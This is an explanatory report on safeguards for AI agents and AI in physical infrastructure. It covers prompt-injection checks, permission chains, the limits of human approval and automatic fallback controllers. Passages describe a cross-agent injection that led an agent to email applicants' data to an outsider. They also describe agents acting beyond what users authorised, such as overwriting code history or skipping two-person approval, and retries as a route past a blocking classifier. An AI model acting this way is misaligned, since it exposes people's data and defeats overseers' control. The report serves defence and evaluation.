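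The attacks that still succeeded crossed from one agent to another. In a demonstration, three agents, each protected by CaMeL, had to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. The first agent read a database containing a hidden instruction and correctly treated the text as data. The coordinating agent then pasted the summary into its request to the third agent, which treats whatever its caller writes as a trusted instruction. The third agent emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. Peters-Gill and colleagues prevented this by sending untrusted values through a separate channel that the receiving agent's planning model can't read. No attacks succeeded after this change, but the share of AssetOpsBench tasks completed fell by a further 3.2 percentage points on average.

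### Fixed rules and model-based checks

The distributor's pseudocode uses only fixed rules, so the same order and records always produce the same answer. Aegis works the same way. It searches the text of each request for 22 patterns that indicate known attacks, then applies the deployer's policies. It added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, which is negligible compared with the time a model takes to reply.

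Fixed rules can't determine whether a delivery note makes sense or whether a user meant to authorise a deletion, so developers add a model for such cases. The system in *AgentTrust* (2026) applies 170 rules and passes only ambiguous actions to a model. It reached the right verdict in 95% of its developers' own 300 scenarios. *Parallax* (2026) also uses a model to judge actions that depend on context. The model in *AgentBouncer* (2026) examines the requests that a running program makes to the operating system, so it can stop a harmless-looking script when it tries to overwrite a password file.

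Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar combination. Fixed rules allow edits inside the project folder and actions that can't change anything, such as reading files. A model classifies everything else. It first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, erring towards blocking, and reasons at length only about the actions it flags.

| Check | Harmful actions missed | Harmless actions stopped |
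|---|---|---|
| Aegis | 0 of 48 | 6 of 500 (1.2%) |
| *Parallax*, default setting | 3 of 280 (1.1%) | 0 of 50 |
| *Parallax*, strictest setting | 0 of 280 | 36% of 50 |
| *AgentBouncer* | 36 of 340 (10.6%) | 3.4% of tool calls met a wrong refusal, and 0.25% failed |
| Auto mode, first stage only | 6.6% of 52 | 8.5% of 10,000 |
| Auto mode, both stages | 17% of 52 | 0.4% of 10,000 |

The rows can't be used to rank the products, because each developer used different attacks, but they do show that stricter checks catch more attacks and also block more legitimate actions. At its strictest setting, the system in *Parallax* caught the remaining three attacks but stopped more than a third of legitimate actions. Auto mode's second stage removes most of the false alarms but increases the number of dangerous actions that get through.

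Aegis's perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks, because Yuan and colleagues selected the 48 attacks from documented techniques, which Aegis's patterns are also designed to find. Even if the attacks had been a random sample of future ones, catching all 48 would be compatible with a miss rate of up to 6%, by the same calculation as for the distributor's 3,000 clean orders. Twenty-two of the attacks were database attacks or prompt injections, and only two were attempts to send data out. None resembled an order in the wrong unit, which contains no suspicious text. The six false alarms were all database queries containing the word "OR". *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), written partly by Aegis's developers, concludes only that checks of this kind are practical to run.

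The auto mode figures come from more realistic material. The 52 harmful actions were real cases in which Claude, while working for Anthropic's employees, did more than the user had authorised. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated vague consent as sufficient. Asking Claude to "clean up" a proposed code change does not authorise it to overwrite the project's history.

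The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. This keeps injected text away from the classifier and prevents the agent from persuading it to approve a command. However, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up a job number or invented it.

When auto mode blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and may try something else, so a false alarm usually leads to one retry. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, a person has to step in. Retries also give an agent more chances to get past the classifier. If it tried three versions of a dangerous command, and the classifier had an independent 17% chance of missing each one, the chance of at least one getting through would be 1 − 0.83³, or 43%. Anthropic instructs Claude not to work around a refusal, but Claude could still fail to follow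 that instruction.

Auto mode has since improved. Anthropic reported that in a later test auto mode blocked 937 of 1,053 planted commands (89%). These commands were clearly dangerous, so they were probably easier to recognise than the 52 real cases. After changes prompted by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, auto mode's miss rate on artificial attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic also added a category of actions that the classifier should never approve, even at the user's request, such as sending secrets outside the organisation. The company still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

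The distributor should use fixed rules for anything it can express as a number or a list. A model is more useful for checking the delivery note, and it should be able to block or escalate an order but never override the spending limit. Fixed rules are weak at recognising wording, as the ROGUE-AI tests showed when the same harm took a different form.

### Whose permissions should the agent use?

All these checks depend on the first step, identifying who is acting. The simplest arrangement is to let the agent use the buyer's login, but the agent then has all of the buyer's access, and the purchasing system's records don't distinguish between the agent and the buyer. Controls designed for people may also stop working. For example, the two-person approval that Amazon's Kiro normally needs did not apply when it ran with an engineer's permissions.

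An agent with its own identity can have narrower permissions than the buyer it works for, and a manager can revoke them without locking the buyer out. Microsoft's *Securing MCP* describes a system that gives each agent a cryptographic identity and identifies it on every tool call. But a separate identity creates a risk called the *confused deputy*, in which someone with little authority gets a program with more authority to act for them. For example, a trainee who may spend $1,000 could ask an agent with a $20,000 limit to place a $15,000 order, and a system that checks only the agent's identity would allow it.

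Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, proposes that a request should carry the whole chain of people and agents behind it, and that its authority should be only what they all have in common:

authority of a request = user's permissions ∩ first agent's permissions ∩ second agent's permissions ∩ …

The trainee's order then has a limit of $1,000. A senior buyer with a $100,000 limit can order up to $20,000 through the agent and has to place larger orders personally. This is why the pseudocode takes the lower of the two limits. According to Tallam, common policy engines such as Open Policy Agent and Cedar don't support such chains directly, because they assess each request separately and for a single identity. A company can still use them for individual rules and track the chain in its own software.

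Anthropic expects the eventual answer to blend the two arrangements. For each session, its desktop agent, Cowork, already gets a token that has fewer permissions than the user and that administrators can revoke separately. Delegation remains difficult. When one Claude agent hands work to another, the second receives the task as though a user had written it. Auto mode therefore reviews the task at the handoff, when it can still compare the task with the user's request. Nian and colleagues report that Aegis records the agent that made a call but not the full chain behind it.

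Some requests don't come from a user. If the distributor's agent restocks the warehouse at 3 a.m. on a schedule, there is no buyer's limit to apply. The agent needs its own identity and spending limit, and a named manager responsible for both.

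## When does human approval prevent harm?

When the distributor's check escalates the order for 600 bottles of olive oil, it only pauses the order. A buyer still has to notice that the agent ordered cases instead of single bottles. If she approves the order without comparing the figures, the oil will still arrive after a short delay.

### What an approver needs

A buyer asked to approve "olive oil, 50 cases, $15,000" is unlikely to notice that the units are wrong unless she can also see that the company sells 50 bottles a week and has time to compare the two figures. The timing of the request also matters. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch an error in the details of a later step. For example, a buyer who agreed on Monday to "restock oils" has not checked the units in Tuesday's order.

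It is harder to give reviewers skill than to give them time. A trainee approving an order may not know that the supplier sells oil by the case, and extra time won't help her much.

An approver's freedom to refuse depends on her employer. A buyer with an hourly target for clearing orders has a reason to approve them. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend that companies drop such targets and choose approvers who don't benefit from the approval. Refusing also has to be practical. If the buyer can only accept or reject an order, rejecting it may leave the shelf empty, so she should be able to correct it herself. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Amazon's service for building agents offers both a plain confirmation and a mode that lets a person change the details.

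Finally, approval must come before the action. Once the supplier's truck has left, a review can reveal the mistake but not prevent it. The model that resets the cold store's cooling every minute leaves no time for approval.

### What a 97% approval rate means

Anthropic's usage data showed that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts. In August 2026, Anthropic put the figure at 97%. The company attributes much of this to *approval fatigue*, in which people pay less attention to each request as the number of requests grows.

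A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because most requests may be sound. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which ten are harmful. A careful user rejects those ten and another 20 that she would rather handle differently, so she approves 97%. A user who rejects 30 requests at random also approves 97%, but will probably let all ten harmful ones through. Users of Claude Code reject 39% of the plans it proposes, so they do read some of what they see. But people may reject a plan as a matter of taste, so this rate is weak evidence of whether they would spot a dangerous command.

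Measuring attention requires knowing which requests are harmful. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one such command, so these two rates come from different people, and those with long sessions may have differed in other ways. The testers also had no code of their own to lose, and Anthropic published the study to support making its automatic check, auto mode, the default. Even so, the 13.6% rejection rate is much better evidence of inattention than the 97% figure.

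Auto mode missed 116 of the same commands, and the testers caught only six of those. Requiring both approvals would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the software's.

Some users avoid the prompts. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point switched off approval or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with approval switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports about agents and files and found that user review contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without its effect on the files.

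Anthropic's first remedy was to add a sandbox to Claude Code, which cut approval prompts by 84%. That figure doesn't measure whether users read the remaining prompts more carefully.

### How people handle wrong advice

An approver can pay attention and still defer to the machine. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's advice despite evidence against it. Researchers measure it by deliberately giving people some wrong advice.

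*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. The table compares their results with those of an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises. In that experiment, 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI product.

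| People and task | With correct advice | With wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced radiologists rating mammograms | 79.7% rated correctly | 19.8% |
| Very experienced radiologists, same task | 82.3% rated correctly | 45.5% |
| Physicians diagnosing written cases | Average score of 84.9% | 73.3%, with half the advice wrong |

The physicians' loss looks smaller partly because their average includes three cases with sound advice. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of the physicians consulted the chatbot.

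Other experiments have found much less automation bias. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI model's estimate. In 38 of 560 assessments (7%), wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgement about whether the sample was above a 25% threshold. In 29, correct advice led them to fix a wrong judgement. Time pressure did not change the 7% rate but made the resulting errors larger. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the American public followed wrong advice in 9.0% of trials and West Point cadets in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice.

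The task and the people explain some of this variation. *A Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. The evidence for this bias was weaker when experts did work similar to their own jobs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions and corrected fewer of the wrong ones when a correction took extra work.

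The timing of the advice may also matter. The experts in the tumour study made their own estimates before they saw the advice, while a buyer who approves an order sees the agent's quantity first. For a few expensive items, the distributor could ask her to enter a quantity before showing her the agent's. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this kind of advance commitment.

Reviewing an agent's finished work is even closer to the buyer's task. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers completed six tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied tests didn't detect. The instructions had warned that the tests covered only basic functions. In the first round, participants fixed the hidden defect in 10 of 36 tasks (28%). In 34 of the 43 cases where participants missed a defect, they rated their confidence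 at 4 or 5 out of 5, so asking approvers how sure they were would not have revealed the problem.

Time spent and programming skill better predicted whether participants resolved a defect. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes where they didn't, although finding and fixing a defect takes time. Beginners resolved 17% of defects and advanced programmers 57%. Vigilance also faded quickly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between. These samples are small, but they suggest that an agent that is nearly always right is especially hard to supervise.

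### Cigna's 1.2-second reviews

People approved decisions prepared by software long before companies used AI agents. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PxDx, a system at the American health insurer Cigna that compared the diagnosis on a claim with a list of accepted tests and treatments. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors used it to deny more than 300,000 payment requests in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former employees said that doctors signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files.

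Reviewing 300,000 cases takes 100 hours at 1.2 seconds each and would take 10,000 hours at two minutes each. Cigna sent its doctors a monthly scorecard showing how many of these cases they had handled. One patient appealed the denial of a $350 blood test, and seven months after the test an outside doctor ruled that it had been necessary. Cigna expected only about 5% of patients to appeal, so appeals could not make up for the lack of review.

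Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete, and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. In a later statement, Cigna (2023) described PxDx as a way to speed up payment for common, relatively low-cost procedures. It said that the system only matches codes, without algorithms or AI, and that medical directors review the claims whose codes don't match. The reviews took place after treatment, so in Cigna's view they denied no care. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Cigna hit with class action alleging it used an algorithm*, Cigna said PxDx denials made up about 1% of its claims. In these replies, Cigna didn't explain how a doctor could examine a claim in 1.2 seconds, if that average is right.

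Laws such as the EU's AI Act require human oversight of some systems, but a requirement alone doesn't give reviewers more time. Mitchell and colleagues, citing work that includes Ben Green's critique of oversight policies, object that governance frameworks list what overseers must do but barely address whether people can do it for each decision. A company can then cite a reviewer's signature as a safeguard even when it adds no protection.

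### Review everything, or only some orders?

Reviewing each of the 400 daily orders for two minutes would take more than 13 hours, so the distributor would need two full-time reviewers and would still have no cover for nights or holidays. If it has one buyer who can spare two hours a day, she can spend 18 seconds on every order or three minutes on each of 40 orders.

Reviewing only some orders catches more mistakes if

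share of bad orders selected × chance of catching one carefully > chance of catching one quickly

Suppose a reviewer would catch 75% of bad orders if she spent three minutes on each order she reviewed, and 45% if she spent 18 seconds. For her to catch at least as many by reviewing only the orders a rule selects, the rule must select at least 60% of the bad ones. With eight bad orders a day, she catches 3.6 on average when she reviews every order quickly, 4.5 when the rule selects six of the bad ones, and three when it selects four. If her quick reviews catch only 13.6%, as those of Anthropic's testers did, the rule needs to select only 18% of the bad orders.

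The formula treats all mistakes alike, but the distributor should care most about the most expensive ones. The distributor could send the buyer all orders that are unusually large for the item, such as the olive oil, and those it can't reverse. A $3,000 order of fresh fish may deserve her time more than $18,000 of cleaning supplies that the supplier will take back. Selecting orders this way may also help her stay alert, because if six of her 40 orders are bad, she sees a mistake about once in seven orders instead of once in 50.

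Nobody reviews the unselected orders, so the buyer should also check a few of them at random. Checking five a day covers 300 orders in 60 days. If all 300 are sound and errors are independent, the error rate among unselected orders is probably below 1%.

The plan also needs a limit on the approver's workload. If a faulty price list made the check escalate 200 orders in one morning, reviewing them would take her ten hours, and she would be tempted to rush. The program should pause the agent when the queue exceeds what she can review. Without a limit, an attacker could also overload her deliberately. The Singapore Consensus cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to tire approvers out before the harmful request arrives.

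### Do the remedies work?

A plain statement of an action's consequences may help an approver, although the evidence is still uncertain. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) recruited 80 volunteers to approve or deny an agent's requests. In one scenario, a user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals, but the agent asks to send a file built from the raw invoices. The file name and recipient both look fine. Each participant saw one of four designs and judged six harmful and six harmless requests.

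| What the approver saw | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

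Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Stating the consequence, rather than leaving people to work it out from the log, added 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, with a 95% interval from a 3.8-point loss to a 19.7-point gain. Half of the requests were harmful, far more than a buyer would see, so a buyer's miss rate could be higher. When the harm depended on a chain of steps, people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with either design. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new display of an agent's steps made users more confident, especially when they were wrong.

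*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial with 72 physicians in which warnings about doubtful advice helped. Half of the AI recommendations were wrong. Some physicians saw only the recommendations. The others also saw the chatbot's general accuracy and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on three other models' ratings, and they scored 7.6 points higher.

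Fewer prompts don't necessarily lead to better decisions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through 18 simulated actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who were asked about every action blocked 59.6% of these seven. Another group first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for types of action. They saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but blocked only about 40% of the excessive actions. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. Yan assigned some later recruits directly to the rules group, so the comparison is not fully random, and 18 actions in about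 11 minutes are too few to test fatigue. The study still suggests that the distributor should enforce its firm decisions with blocks instead of more prompts.

So far, there is better evidence that planted test cases measure how well reviewers catch errors than that they help reviewers catch more. Mitchell and colleagues propose inserting known errors among the requests and giving a reviewer a break, a change of task or retraining when she misses them. The distributor could plant 20 false orders a month, provided its software stops them before they reach a supplier. If the buyer caught ten, her true detection rate could still be anywhere from about 27% to 73%, so one month's results are not enough to judge her by. Telling her the results may help her improve. When Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their first three solutions had done, the share of hidden defects they resolved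 rose from 28% to 51%. The study had no comparison group, so practice could explain part of the rise.

Requiring two buyers to approve an order helps less when both read the same misleading summary, because they will tend to make the same mistake, and each may rely on the other to look. If each buyer independently missed 25% of bad orders, both would miss only about 6%. The overlap between Anthropic's testers and its automatic check shows how much less a second opinion can help than this calculation suggests. A second review also doubles the time needed, so it makes most sense for a few irreversible payments, with the second person working from the supplier's own documents. Mitchell and colleagues propose extra reviewers for consequential actions, along with rotation and enforced breaks, but did not test these measures.

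### What people can add

The case for human approval is strongest when the approver is an expert who can see the evidence. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports a randomised trial of AMIE, a medical model. General cardiologists found clinically significant fabrications in 6.5% of its responses. They caught most of the fabrications, and the doctors and the model together made fewer errors overall. The doctors were working through a patient's case, so checking the model was part of their job.

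Approval can also prevent some harm when the approvers aren't experts. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, 80 of the harmful requests shown with a consequence statement looked acceptable on their own and were harmful only because of earlier steps. Volunteers rejected 58 of them. This rate is well below the simulated approver's perfect score in the ROGUE-AI tests, but it measures decisions made by real people.

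A person may also know something that no record contains. If the buyer heard that morning that a supplier was about to go bankrupt, she would reject a $15,000 prepayment to it even though every rule allows the payment. She can't use that knowledge on an order she never sees, and she is unlikely to use it on the 300th order of the day. The distributor benefits more from her review if it lets fixed limits handle the ordinary orders and gives her a short list that she has time to question.

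## How are AI outputs kept within safe limits in physical infrastructure?

A person can't approve every setting chosen by the model that adjusts the distributor's cold store each minute, and the same is true of most models that control equipment directly. Engineers had this problem with complex controllers long before they used AI. They usually let the complex controller act, but surround it with simpler devices that keep the process within fixed limits.

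*Operational technology* means programmable systems that monitor or control physical equipment, such as the computers that run power grids, waterworks, factories and building heating. A purchasing system can hold a doubtful order for an hour with little harm, but a water tank keeps filling while a command is on hold. Blocking a command can therefore be dangerous, because it may be the command that closes the valve. A command that was right when the model computed it can also be wrong by the time it reaches the equipment two minutes later. Such errors may cause a flood or an injury, which restoring a backup cannot undo.

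CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written with eight other US and allied agencies, groups uses of AI by the layer of a plant in which they occur. Predictive models are typically used in the lower layers, from sensors and valves up to site-wide supervision, and language models in the business networks above. Many of the models that adjust valves and fans are trained with *reinforcement learning*, in which a model learns which actions earn the highest score, for example by using the least energy.

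### A simple controller behind a complex one

Engineers originally proposed the *Simplex architecture* to test new controllers on safety-critical systems. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts. A high-performance controller, which nobody has proved safe, normally runs the equipment. A monitor watches the equipment's state and decides when continuing would be dangerous, at which point a simple, safe controller takes over. Designers have to work out the rule for switching between controllers separately for each system.

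Suppose a water company lets a model control the valve that fills a tank, so that it can pump when electricity is cheap. The tank overflows at 10 m. The level rises by at most 0.2 m a minute, and the fallback, which simply closes the valve, needs three minutes. In the worst case, water flows in at the full rate for all three. The monitor therefore has to switch no later than

10 − 3 × 0.2 = 9.4 m

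If the sensor can read 0.1 m too low, a reading of 9.4 m may mean a true level of 9.5 m, so the monitor has to switch at a reading of 9.3 m. If the monitor checks the level only once a minute, the water can rise another 0.2 m between checks, so the threshold has to fall to 9.1 m.

This calculation doesn't depend on the model. Even if the model is badly trained or an attacker controls it, the tank won't overflow as long as the monitor and the valve work and the model can't alter them. In return, the company gives up some space at the top of the tank.

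A more detailed calculation can recover part of that space. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes monitors that use *reachability analysis*, which computes the states the equipment could reach from its current state. If the supply pump is locked at a quarter of its speed, the level can rise by only 0.05 m a minute. With continuous readings, the monitor could then wait until the level reaches 9.75 m before intervening. This works only if the analysis finishes before its result is out of date and the pump really cannot speed up.

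The fallback doesn't need to match the model's performance. Closing the valve prevents a flood, but it stops the company from using cheap electricity. In Auto GCAS, a system that keeps aircraft from hitting the ground, the fallback is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls it up, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021). The manoeuvre is unsuitable for normal flying, but engineers can test it far more thoroughly than they could test every possible flight.

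Control also has to return to the model at some point. In the traditional design, the fallback stays in control forever after a switch. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) adds a way to return control to the neural controller, and retrains that controller after it has proposed something unsafe. At the tank, the level for switching back has to be well below the level for switching away. If the model regained control at 9.29 m, it could reopen the valve at once and force another switch. Waiting until the level drops to 8.5 m avoids this.

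Designers usually prove in advance that the fallback is safe, which is easy when it only closes a valve and hard when it is complex. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, showed that checks during operation can replace that proof. In one case study, groups of F-16 aircraft controlled by neural networks provably avoided collisions, even though the networks occasionally produced unsafe commands.

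### Correcting a command

*Shielding* blocks or replaces a model's unsafe commands but otherwise leaves the model in charge, whereas Simplex takes control away from it. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) applies shielding to simulated power grids. A learned policy chooses the long-term strategy, and a layer of fixed rules filters out actions that would break a physical limit, such as how much heat a line can take. The usual alternative, subtracting points for violations during training, makes violations less common, but a filter rules them out if its predictions are right. The policy and filter together also worked on a large grid that the policy had not trained on.

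A *control barrier function* makes the correction gradual by limiting how fast the equipment may approach a limit. For the tank, let b be the remaining margin, 9.3 m minus the level reading. The filter requires that

rate of change of b ≥ −α × b

where α sets how quickly the margin may shrink. Since the margin shrinks exactly as fast as the water rises, the level may rise by at most α × b. With α = 0.1 per minute, the limits are as follows.

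| Level reading | Remaining margin | Fastest rise allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 7.3 m | 2 m | 0.2 m a minute, the full inflow |
| 8.3 m | 1 m | 0.1 m a minute |
| 9.1 m | 0.2 m | 0.02 m a minute |
| 9.3 m | None | No rise |

The filter applies the permitted command closest to the model's output, so most commands pass unchanged. If the model's command is full inflow when the level is 8.3 m, the filter halves the inflow. The level approaches 9.3 m more and more slowly and never passes it.

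The function b counts as a control barrier function only if every safe state has at least one available command that satisfies the condition, so α has to suit the equipment. With α = 1, the filter would allow full inflow up to 9.1 m, and the flow would then have to fall faster than a valve that takes three minutes to close can reduce it. A company can use both methods, with the filter correcting ordinary commands and the Simplex fallback closing the valve if the reading still reaches 9.3 m.

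### When the guarantees fail

These guarantees depend on an accurate model of the plant, reliable sensors and a working fallback. If a storm makes the level in the tank rise by up to 0.3 m a minute, it can climb 0.9 m while the valve closes. If the system switches to the fallback at a reading of 9.3 m, when the true level may be 9.4 m, the level can reach 10.3 m, which is over the top of the tank.

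Data from normal operation may not reveal such an error. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a report on trials by Google and the equipment maker Trane, describes a model trained on records from a conventional controller. That controller had repeated many of the same actions, so the model often learned to ignore actions when predicting what would happen next. Its predictions fitted the records well but were no use for choosing between actions.

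Sensors also fail in ways that a fixed allowance doesn't cover. If the tank's sensor sticks at 9 m, the monitor will never switch to the fallback. In the Google and Trane trials, temperature readings drifted, then jumped when somebody recalibrated the sensors. A deployer can compare two sensors of different types and switch to the fallback when they disagree, provided the fallback doesn't rely on the faulty sensor.

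The fallback can break too, so hazardous plants often have an independent safety system with its own sensor, logic and means of acting. At the tank, this could be a float switch at 9.7 m that opens a drain large enough to carry away the full inflow. If the drain opens within a minute, the level stays below 10 m even when the valve jams.

This second system adds more protection the more independent it is of the first. If the valve and the drain each fail in one emergency in 100, and the failures are unrelated, both fail in one emergency in 10,000. But if power cuts cause a tenth of the valve failures and also disable the drain, both fail in about one in 900. Connecting the drain to the same network as the model would create another shared weakness.

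These devices enforce only the limits that someone has specified. The overflow rules would let the model empty the tank and leave a town without water, so the company also needs to set a minimum water level. In a complicated plant, the limits can conflict. The Google and Trane engineers sometimes found that a combination of rules left no permitted action, and they had to work out with the building's manager which rules were necessary.

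### The December 2025 guidance

The nine agencies' voluntary guidance sets out four principles: understand AI, consider whether and how to use it in operational technology, establish governance and testing, and build in oversight and failsafes. The second includes asking whether an established technology would do the job. NSA (2025), the US National Security Agency's summary, advises using AI only where clear benefits outweigh the risks.

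The agencies prefer designs in which the plant pushes data out to the AI system, so the AI system has no lasting connection into the plant. Where data has to cross into business networks, they recommend one-way transfer. With these measures, an attacker who takes over the AI system has no open route to the plant's valves.

One-way transfer works well for a model that predicts when a generator will need repairs. A model that controls cooling has to send commands back, so the deployer could allow a return path that carries only a few settings and have equipment on site check each one.

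The agencies say that people remain responsible for physical safety. They advise limiting how much AI actively controls without a person involved, because of concerns about safety and delay, and they warn that problems can escalate before operators notice. For AI that actively changes how equipment is controlled, they suggest using safety thresholds or readings from other sensors to determine when a person steps in. At the tank, an alarm at 8.8 m would give an operator at least two and a half minutes before the fallback acts at 9.3 m. That might be enough time to check a second gauge, but not to diagnose a faulty model.

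As a failsafe, the agencies want AI-enabled processes to be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control. Operators should set thresholds for when to revert, and add the new ways the AI can fail to their existing safety and emergency procedures. The agencies also warn that staff who rely on AI can lose the manual skills they would need during a failure. A plant whose fallback is manual operation should therefore practise it. Since some industrial devices now come with AI built in, the agencies suggest asking suppliers for a way to switch off AI features.

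Their firmest advice is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. They warn that these models are unreliable and can give plausible but false answers. This advice would rule out using a language model to monitor the tank, but not to draft maintenance plans. OATI's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* describes a deployment at California's grid operator that is closer to the second use. The software company's agents help review the more than 700 requests that arrive each day to take power plants and lines out of service, but they don't operate the grid.

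The agencies recommend testing first on dedicated test equipment, then on more realistic systems that include real hardware, and finally in production. Tests at Sandia National Laboratories in the US followed this pattern. Researchers connected AI voltage controls to commercial inverters, which link sources such as solar panels to the grid, while a simulator generated changing grid conditions. One researcher told Sandia Lab News that simulations don't really capture communication problems with real equipment. Such problems could cause the delay that the tank's three-minute calculation leaves out.

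### Google's cooling system

Google had connected a cloud-based model to physical equipment well before this guidance. In 2016 its data centres began using a system that recommended cooling settings. Operators found the recommendations took too much effort to carry out, so Google let a new system apply the settings itself. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes how the new system worked.

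Every five minutes, the system collected readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use, and the system discarded any action whose predicted effects were too uncertain. It checked the best remaining actions against safety constraints that the operators had written, then sent them to the data centre. The local control system there checked them against its own constraints before changing anything.

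Operators could switch from AI control to the site's conventional rules at any time. If the system violated a constraint, it automatically moved to a neutral state, gradually enough to avoid a sudden change in cooling. This design is close to Simplex combined with a shield, although Gamble and Gao don't use those terms. Google also kept the model within a narrower range of settings than the equipment allowed, accepting smaller savings.

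The reported improvement in cooling efficiency grew from 12% at launch to about 30% nine months later. Gamble and Gao measured this against the data centres' own past performance, so changes in weather or equipment could account for part of it. They report that the system was operating safely, but don't say how often the local checks rejected an action or an operator took over, which would have been the best evidence of whether the safeguards were needed.

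The later trials with Trane give stronger evidence of savings. For three months, at a university and a large commercial building, the engineers alternated daily between the learned controller and the conventional one. They excluded the first two hours after each switch and compared hours with similar weather and demand. The learned controller used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts these trials as evidence for reinforcement learning in cooling. It does not count the data-centre system, because no public primary source establishes that the system used reinforcement learning.

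The trials also show that a check can guarantee limits on a controller's actions but not on the results of those actions. The controller had to obey 59 constraints on its own actions, such as how far a valve may open. Because software can test a command before sending it, the engineers could require that the controller never broke these constraints. Another 24 constraints applied to later sensor readings, such as room temperature. The controller could only predict whether an action would violate these, so it added a margin for its own uncertainty and rejected actions that looked risky. It still broke some of them at times, at a rate comparable to the conventional controller's, and some were too tight for either controller to meet.

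### Cooling, grids and process plants since 2024

Newer deployments give models more direct control, but *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that evidence from deployments has not kept up with the algorithms.

The most detailed results come from a commercial data centre in China. In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used a model to set the fans and water valves of cooling units in two server rooms during 2024. The operator at first let the model control only 4 of the 10 or 11 units in a room, then 6, and finally all of them. When the model controlled only 4 units, a bad setting would have had less effect, because conventional controllers still ran the rest.

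Over more than 2,000 hours, Zhan and colleagues found no violations of the temperature limit and energy savings of 14% to 21%. The savings refer only to the cooling units' energy use relative to the servers'. They exclude the chillers, which can use a little more energy because the model tended to slow the fans and open the cold-water valves slightly wider. Zhan and colleagues also compared periods with similar server loads, some of them months apart, rather than alternating controllers day by day.

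The clean safety record is encouraging but short. Two thousand hours without a violation are compatible with about one violation a month, by the same calculation used for the distributor's 3,000 orders. Even that estimate may be too low, because neighbouring hours are far from independent. The model had learned to avoid high temperatures through penalties in its score, which discourage violations but don't rule them out. In a small test room, two other learning methods saved energy but let the servers' air supply get too warm.

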